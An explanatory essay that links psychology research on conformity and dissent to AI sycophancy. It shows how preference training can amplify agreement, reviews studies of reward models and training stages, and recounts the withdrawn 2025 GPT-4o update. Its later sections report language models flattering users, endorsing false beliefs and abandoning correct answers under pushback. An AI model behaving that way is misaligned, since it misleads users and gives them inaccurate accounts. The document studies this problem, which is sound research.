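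Moscovici argued that minorities change people's private views more than their public answers. In his experiment, participants who had heard a consistent minority call blue slides green later classed more ambiguous blue-green discs as green than those who had not. The shift was larger among participants who had not said "green" aloud themselves. A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues also found that minorities had the most influence on private measures only indirectly related to what they had argued for. Moscovici later claimed that a minority could even change the colour of the afterimage people see after viewing a slide, but attempts to replicate this largely failed to support his explanation.

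If minorities mainly change private opinions, people may adopt a dissenter's view without telling her. She then helps the group decide better but gets little approval for it, much as Carol's honest vote in a cascade helps the others but not her.

Moscovici's confederates were also wrong, so their influence is not evidence that dissenters tend to be right. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that even mistaken dissent can be useful because it makes others look at a problem in more ways. In an experiment with Julianne Kwan, participants looked for words in strings of letters after learning that either a majority or a minority of other people had first noticed the word spelled backwards. Participants in the majority condition tended to search backwards too. Those in the minority condition searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words overall.

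Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found a similar benefit in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Groups of three had to choose the best job candidate, and each member knew different facts about the candidates. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best candidate more often than groups that started out agreeing on a wrong one, even when no member had favoured the best candidate at first. Disagreement made them discuss the facts for longer, and they shared more of what they knew.

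Dissent can also spread. Nemeth and Cynthia Chiles had participants hear a minority call blue slides green, as in Moscovici's experiment. When these participants later faced a majority that called red slides orange, they yielded much less than people who had seen no dissent. Unlike Asch's ally, who supported the participant's own answer, this minority had been wrong about a different colour and had left the room. The participants seem to have learned that a person can contradict a group.

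### Asking someone to disagree

A group that wants the benefits of dissent but has no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against whatever the others favour. Nobody can hold the objections against her, so she needs no idiosyncrasy credit. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared three versions of this role with a person who sincerely disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

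A person's sincere disagreement is informative even apart from her arguments, because it shows that some evidence or reasons persuaded her and that she thought them worth speaking up about. A devil's advocate would object whether the plan was good or bad, so the group can learn only from what she says. People may also feel they have done their duty once they have answered a devil's advocate, whereas a colleague who really disagrees will still disagree afterwards.

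In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, groups of managers and employees chose an investment and could then ask for expert articles before making a final decision. Groups whose members had agreed from the start preferred articles that supported their choice. Sincere disagreement among members largely removed this bias, while a devil's advocate only reduced it.

Devil's advocates can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's plan than when they received only the expert's advice. Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no opposition, while Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters, so both can be right. If someone on a team sincerely disagrees, the chair should probably let that person speak. If everyone agrees, or nobody dares to object, appointing a devil's advocate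 is better than hearing no objections.

### Disagreeing to impress

Some people gain status by visibly breaking a norm. Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2014), in *The Red Sneakers Effect*, asked shop assistants in expensive Milan boutiques to judge imaginary customers. The assistants thought a woman in gym clothes was more likely to buy something, or to be a celebrity, than one in a dress and fur coat. Passers-by in the city, who knew less about such shops, did not think so. Students rated an unshaven professor in a T-shirt higher in status than a clean-shaven one in a tie, but only if he taught at a prestigious university.

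The effect depended on observers thinking that the person knew the norm and had chosen to break it. They inferred that someone who could ignore the rules without serious consequences must be successful. This resembles Hollander's credit in reverse, since observers infer a person's standing from how much that person deviates.

An example with invented numbers shows how this inference can be reasonable and how it can fail. Suppose 20% of professors are stars, and half the stars but only a tenth of the others teach in a T-shirt. A professor in a T-shirt then has a 56% chance of being a star. If the share of the others who wear T-shirts rises to 40% because they want to look successful, that chance falls to 24%, barely above the 20% for all professors.

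Most of these studies concern clothes and first impressions, so the results may not extend to disagreement at work. They do show that people can break with a group to win admiration. Normative influence, the desire for social approval that usually leads people to conform, can therefore also lead them not to.

In *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations*, Willis and Hollander (1963) criticised researchers for placing all behaviour on a single scale from conformity to nonconformity. They distinguished independence, in which a person gives little weight to what the group expects, from anticonformity, in which she deliberately goes against it. An anticonformist depends on the group as much as a conformist does, because she has to know what it thinks before she can say the opposite.

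*Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* defines conformity and anticonformity as departures from what a person would have chosen without knowing others' choices, and shows that evaluation by peers can encourage either one. To win approval, a young academic whose colleagues prize originality might attack an accepted theory, while an employee might praise his manager's plan. Someone can also conform to one group by defying another, as when a teenager breaks the school's dress code by dressing like her friends.

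Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues reported in 2006 that men who had read a romantic story became more likely to go against a group's opinion on matters of taste, but only when this would make them unique rather than part of a small minority. The story did not have this effect on questions with a correct answer, where the men could have turned out to be wrong. The pattern looks like showing off. The evidence calls for caution, however, because in *Romance, Risk, and Replication* (2015), David Shanks and colleagues failed to reproduce several related effects of romantic stories on men's choices and found signs of selective reporting in that literature.

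A single agreement or disagreement therefore can't show whether someone is thinking independently. A better test is to change what the group says while keeping her evidence the same. If a manager forecasts 10,000 customers whether her colleagues expect 8,000 or 16,000, she is judging independently of them. If she forecasts 12,000 when they expect 8,000 and 10,000 when they expect 16,000, she is moving away from their view, and they learn less about the market from her forecast than they may think.

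## How training on human approval can teach AI systems to agree

The same test works on a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can ask one question several times and change only what the user claims to believe. Many models give different answers depending on that belief. One possible reason is that developers train them on human approval.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

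A language model begins as a program that predicts text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of writing and keep adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage, but it may follow a question with another question, as in a quiz, instead of an answer.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it uses examples written by people and by existing models.

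Writing good examples takes time, and it is usually easier to say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect preference data, which are records of the answers that raters preferred. The raters may be paid workers or users of the product, and sometimes another AI model does the rating. Developers use these records to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. In the most common method, the scores have to fit the raters' choices like this:

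odds that raters prefer answer A to answer B = e^(score of A − score of B)

where e is about 2.72. If raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. A should then score 0.405 more than B, because e^0.405 is 1.5. The reward model has nothing but the raters' choices to learn from, so if they usually choose a false answer, that answer gets the higher score.

Preference training comes last. The language model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the raters are human. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier answers. A reward model is only a rough guide to what people want, and some answers get extremely high scores by mistake.

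### When agreement is a mistake

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's view or self-image when the facts or good judgement call for something else. A model that agrees with a user that Paris is in France is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy. They first classify the user's claim, for example as well supported, refuted, disputed among experts, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. They then judge whether the model should have challenged it.

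Suppose a user writes that a friend's remark hurt her and that the friend meant it to. A model can reasonably accept that she was hurt, but it has only her account of what the friend intended. If it accepts both claims to support her, it is being sycophantic about the friend's motives.

A model may also agree with a false claim because it lacks the information to recognize the error. Researchers can check for this by asking the same question without mentioning the user's opinion, as Asch had some students judge the lines alone.

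### What raters and reward models preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the first detailed evidence that raters and reward models sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. They first tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all long since replaced. The assistants commented more positively on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem when the user said they really liked it, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it, than when the user gave no opinion.

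The assistants also gave up correct answers when a user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%. In another test, Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems that every assistant could match to the right poet, then asked for an analysis of each while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the user's error without correcting it, so these mistakes weren't due to ignorance.

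Sharma and colleagues tested whether human approval had encouraged AI systems to agree with users. They examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices when the other features were equal.

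Their statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters favoured truthful answers too. The method also depends on GPT-4's labels, and agreeable answers may have appealed to raters in other ways that none of the 23 features captured.

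In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a user state each one. For 95% of them, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction. This comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections offered no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time.

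Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The raters could not use the internet. They were not the users who held the false belief, so the agreeing answers did not flatter them, and when they chose one it was probably because they found it convincing. More ratings of the same kind would not fix this, since people who can't tell that an answer is false will keep approving it. In the "yes men" model, too, a manager pays for agreement because she cannot check the facts.

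A preference for some sycophantic answers does not guarantee that training will increase sycophancy overall. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and used Claude 2's reward model to select the best. Selecting from more answers made the result less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes about poets both increased. The reward model's choices were less sycophantic when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored, which shows that it could have done better.

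Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes much of the behaviour to earlier stages of training.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

The mixed results raise the question of when preference training increases agreement and when it reduces it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) answers this mathematically. It counts a response as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief that the user states or implies. For example, a user who asks why all the experts lie about climate change implies that they do.

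They start with the model as it is before preference training, when it gives each possible answer with some probability. Training aims for high scores but penalises large changes. If it works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the optimisation strength, meaning how hard training pushes for high scores. At zero nothing changes. As β rises, probability moves towards the answers with the highest scores.

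Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model initially agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 to 40, so it scores 0.405 more than the correction. Each unit of optimisation strength then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5:

odds of agreement after training = (20/80) × 1.5^β

At strength 1 the odds are 0.375, so the model agrees about 27% of the time. At strength 4 the odds are 1.27, and it agrees 56% of the time. If raters prefer the correction 60 to 40, the same training divides the odds by 1.5 instead.

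| Optimisation strength | Agreement if raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Agreement if raters prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 4 | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | Less than 1% |

Strong optimisation therefore exaggerates raters' preferences. At strength 10, the model agrees with the false claim 94% of the time, although four in ten raters would have chosen the correction. With a weaker preference of 56 to 44, in line with the largest effect of any feature in Sharma and colleagues' data, the model would agree 40% of the time at strength 4, compared with 56% when raters prefer agreement 60 to 40.

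The effect of preference training also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims beforehand. A model that agreed with a false claim only 1% of the time would reach just 5% at strength 4, even if raters preferred agreement 60 to 40. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes, training has little agreement to amplify.

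Answers of the same kind can get different scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, with the highest scores counting for more as optimisation gets stronger. A few very high-scoring answers can therefore determine the outcome. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score one point below every correction, but the tenth is very persuasive and scores 1.5 points above. The average agreeing answer scores worse than a correction, so weak optimisation reduces agreement, from 20% to 16% at strength 1. At strength 4, the persuasive answers become the most common and agreement rises to 91%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a weakly optimised model, would miss this increase.

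### Where the preference comes from

Training amplifies a preference for agreement that is already in raters' scores. Shapira and colleagues show that the comparisons that matter are between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. A reward model can't learn whether agreement is better than correction from two answers that both agree with the user.

Even in these mixed comparisons, agreement can win most of the time without getting a higher average score. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99 to 1 in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. They would then choose agreement 54% of the time. But a 99-to-1 preference implies a score gap more than 11 times as large as a 60-to-40 preference does, so corrections would score higher on average. How strongly raters object to bad agreement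 can therefore matter as much as how often they object.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the second reason will be most common when people rate answers to their own questions. They conjecture that collecting ratings this way produces more sycophantic models than using separate raters, but they have not tested it.

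Researchers have tested how often reward models favour agreement. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when they tentatively suggested a wrong one.

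Shapira and colleagues then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. A pattern like this was to be expected, because the researchers used scores both to sort the questions and to pick the answers, though they sorted the questions using answers from a different model.

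The 30 to 40% is a share of questions, not the rate at which models agree with false claims. On most questions, the scores favoured correction. The researchers also told the model whether to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from those it would usually give. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Real training falls short of both, which could change the size or even the direction of the effect.

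### Charging for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected score = score − λ × A

where A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. In the example with raters who prefer agreement 60 to 40, it is 0.405, which exactly cancels the advantage of the agreeing answer. Agreement then stays at 20% however strong the optimisation. The penalty would not bring it below 20%, because it removes only what preference training would have added.

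This method changes the trained model's answers less than any other way of preventing the increase, by a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. That matters because developers use preference training to improve many qualities besides truthfulness. A separate penalty for every question would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that prevents agreement from rising on average.

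It is hard to detect when an answer endorses a user's false belief. The person or program checking has to recognise the false belief first, but users often only hint at what they believe. The checker then has to decide whether the answer endorses it, and an answer can do so by leaving out the evidence against it. Training also tends to produce the kinds of endorsement that a detector misses.

Suppose the model starts with 15% open agreement and 5% soft agreement, such as praise for the user's "interesting perspective", which the detector doesn't recognise. With a penalty of 0.405 on open agreement alone, training at strength 4 raises total agreement from 20% to 34%, nearly two-thirds of it soft. A developer who relied on the detector would see open agreement fall from 15% to 12% and might conclude that the model had become less sycophantic.

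Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from a reward model's scores reduced sycophancy when the reward model chose among several answers. But *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a related method, which adjusts a reward model's internal activity, could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems. A penalty that also reduces warranted agreement would make a model contradict people who are right.

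### Why users like an adviser who takes their side

Misconceptions can be checked against the facts, but people also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends and family, where there may be no agreed answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with what the user literally said. For example, it might reply "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes that she thinks she did something wrong.

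Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 requests and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, for example, humans affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. A second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate was zero, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On a third set, which described harmful acts such as lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

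The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from the forum, as the person the forum had judged to be at fault. They did not know about that judgement, and they read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

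| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

These figures compare average ratings after sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

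Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or honest. In the second experiment, participants rated a reply lower if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict just as much.

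If developers train on such ratings, they will reward models for advice that makes people less willing to apologise. But participants may have preferred the sycophantic replies partly because they disliked criticism. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the participant had done, and the experiments included no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The experiments therefore can't separate liking agreement from disliking criticism, though either could raise an agreeable answer's score.

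These ratings also came from the experiments and were not used to train a model. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined real training data and found that existing preference datasets reward social sycophancy too, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the difference as small.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, the update, which reached all users on 25 April, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

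OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the problem worse in some cases.

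A change in weighting alone could do this. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.4 points above agreeing answers, while the thumbs signal scores agreeing answers 0.6 points above corrections. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, corrections score 0.1 points higher overall, and training at strength 4 lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 14%. If the two signals have equal weight, agreeing answers score 0.1 points higher, and the same training raises the rate from 20% to 27%. Each signal might still look reasonable when tested separately.

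The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' reaction. That reaction could not reliably reveal whether the model was too eager to please them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published rules for its models, which include a section on avoiding sycophancy.

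Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The case fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues, because users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own questions. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and the update combined several changes. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user approval. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release, even when users like the model.

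### How far the human comparison goes

Preference training resembles the way people learn from approval. Users who received more likes and shares for angry tweets went on to post more of them, and a model that scores well for agreeing with people will agree more often. In both cases the result depends on what the audience rewards, so training can also teach a model to correct people by rewarding corrections.

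A language model that conforms shifts towards the views of whoever is asking, whereas an employee who conforms usually shifts towards those of one group or one boss, and her colleagues soon learn what she claims to believe. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters on both sides of an issue may prefer responses that agree with them, so preference data with equal numbers of users from each side can still teach a model to agree with all of them.

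*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes the clearest case, moral sycophancy, in which a model supports the user in a conflict whichever side the user is on. Since two opponents can't both be completely right, the model must have judged the same conflict inconsistently. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which models validated whichever side's account they received. A person who told two quarrelling colleagues that each was right would risk her reputation because they could compare notes, whereas two users of a chatbot may never meet.

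The timing of the reward also differs. An employee who agrees with her manager may hope for a promotion next month, but a model is scored during training, which is over by the time a user sees its answer. A thumbs-up may affect a later version of the model, but not the one that gave the answer.

This also doesn't require a wish to be liked. People may conform because they fear rejection or enjoy company, though psychologists disagree about how much such feelings contribute. In the worked example, agreement rose from 20% to 56% because training multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.5 four times. The calculation would be the same for a program that picked answers from a list. This doesn't rule out that a model wishes to be liked, but sycophantic answers alone are not evidence that it does.

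## How much AI agreement comes from human approval

If raters prefer agreement, training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable, though the model may have often agreed with users before anyone rated its answers. To measure how much the ratings added, researchers have to test the same model before and after each stage of training, but companies rarely release the intermediate versions. The best evidence therefore comes from a few small models whose developers publish every version and most of the training data.

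*Don't Blame The Preferences* examines three of them: SmolLM3, from the company Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. They have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

### The same model at each stage

Every version took three tests. In the pushback test, a model answered maths and medical questions, and a user then insisted on a different answer, sometimes citing an invented journal article. The score was how often the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In the opinion test, users described their background and beliefs, then asked the model to choose between two positions. An even-handed model would side with the user half the time. The advice test used the *ELEPHANT* questions to measure how often a model validated users, avoided direct guidance or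 accepted a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
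| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the instruction-tuned version's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

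The 92% describes how much sycophancy was already present, not how much each stage added. It comes from Tülu 3's opinion scores, which rose 12.7 points during instruction tuning and another 7.2 during preference training, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the combined rise.

Percentage points also understate changes near the top of the scale. Tülu 3's odds of siding with the user roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 1 to 11.5 to 1. The same doubling would raise a model's agreement rate from 20% to 34%. In the other three rises, the odds grew by between 15% and 39%. The amplification theory of Shapira and colleagues, which is about odds, also allows them to fall. The table is compatible with that theory, but it counts against the common assumption that most sycophancy starts in preference training.

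All three models gave the user's view on about 72% of opinion questions when they had only learned to predict text, so human approval can't explain that agreement. In a typical question, a researcher called Mark introduces himself, states an opinion and asks whether a related claim is true. A program that continues text may be supplying the answer Mark would give rather than flattering him.

OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the last stage of training, after preference training. In this stage, developers reward answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. So a model can start agreeing more with users even when its developers are mainly training it to be correct.

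### Who wrote the training data

The researchers conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than human preferences are. That conclusion is harder to draw because human preferences also influenced the instruction data, a sizable portion of which was written by leading AI models that had already gone through preference training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. For example, five of SmolLM3's instruction datasets have Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in their titles. If Qwen3-32B learned to agree from raters, SmolLM3 could have learned to agree by imitating it, and the habit would have appeared during instruction tuning.

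Human raters also had little to do with the preference stage of these models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a GPT model judged answers that other models had written for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's developers used the same method for about half of their pairs. For most of the rest, they treated an answer from Qwen3-32B as better than one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, without judging either answer. SmolLM3's preference data came from Tülu 3's collection.

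The small average change at this stage is therefore evidence about preferences that AI systems supplied, not about what happens when a company trains a model on the choices of paid raters or its own users, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update it withdrew. None of these studies includes the experiment needed to measure how much sycophancy comes from human approval. That would require training two copies of a model on instruction data that no approval-trained model had written, then training only one of them further on human ratings.

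*Don't Blame The Preferences* includes a small check on human preferences. The researchers recorded how a model's internal activity differed between answers that sided with a user and answers that didn't, then used that difference to score about 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies for sycophancy. The reply that Reddit users preferred had the higher sycophancy score in only about 52% of pairs.

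They also scored the models' training data for sycophancy. Instruction and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all instruction data. The researchers take this to suggest that models are exposed to more sycophancy during instruction tuning.

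But the score probably doesn't measure sycophancy in these texts. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems about named people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle to check a news report. A worked solution to that problem contains no flattery. The researchers note that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named individuals and cheerful words, so the score may partly reflect tone.

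### Learning to give in from neutral examples

Blank and colleagues tested the same versions of OLMo 3 and found a much larger increase in caving after preference training. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. OLMo 3 gave up its right answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the corresponding rise was from 60.5% to 63.8%.

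Users in the milder test usually just said that the answer was wrong, while those in the harsher one named a specific alternative. Blank and colleagues found that naming an alternative made every model give in more often. A model that already gives in to most strong pressure may change little on the harsher test and a lot on the milder one. On the harsher test, the effect of preference training also varied by subject, raising OLMo 3's rate from 46.9% to 53.5% in maths but lowering it from 86.7% to 82.2% in medicine. Both studies found that Tülu 3's rate fell.

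OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one without needing a separate reward model. Few of the answers in these pairs give in to users. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in 11 of roughly 260,000. An AI judge found that about 6% of preferred answers and about 6% of rejected ones endorsed the user's position. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

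Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the answers. On their test, Qwen3-32B gave up right answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student model that learns to write more like the larger model and less like the smaller one improves in many ways, but it also becomes more likely to give in. A student trained only on pairs of answers from these two models gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, the rate was 0.6%.

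They then trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The best predictor of how often a student gave in was

ln(preferred teacher's rate / rejected teacher's rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Suppose the preferred teacher gives in 45% of the time and the rejected one 2%. The ratio is 22.5 and its logarithm is 3.1, which predicts a sycophantic student. Swapping the labels makes it −3.1. If both teachers give in 45% of the time, the logarithm is zero, so even a very sycophantic teacher should add little as long as the rejected teacher is equally sycophantic.

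When Blank and colleagues trained a model only to imitate the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much. The same text can therefore have a much larger effect in preference training than in instruction tuning. This weakens the argument that instruction tuning matters more because it involves more examples.

These results fit the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues, but they challenge the usual explanation for why agreeing answers get high scores. The preference pairs mostly favoured correcting a false premise, yet the student still learned to give in. Human approval might have played a part earlier, if Qwen3-32B learned from human raters to give in, but OLMo 3's training did not require anyone to prefer sycophantic answers.

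### Learning to be warm

Imitation alone can also make a model more sycophantic. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten to be warmer, with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies, without adding any preference training. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

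The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when users said they were sad, even if they stated no belief. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one of the smallest, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably not have noticed a problem.

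The original models had already gone through preference training, and the chatbots in the conversations probably had too. But Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies, and those two did about as well as the originals or better. Any influence of earlier raters on the conversations was present in both versions, so the warm style is the more likely cause. Still, the warmer rewrites may have softened some corrections, in which case the models learned from the content as well as the tone.

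In a further experiment, telling two models to be warm, without retraining them, also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent. The study later appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

Human approval could also lead to sycophancy indirectly, through warmth. If raters like a friendly manner, training on their choices would make models warmer, and warmer models may endorse more false beliefs. This could happen even if no rater ever preferred a false answer to a true one.

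### How much raters favour agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta measured human preferences directly in three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, website users asked their own questions and voted between two models' answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time, for a project designed to capture differences in values. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them.

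| Collection | Preferred answer more validating | Equally validating | Preferred answer less validating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

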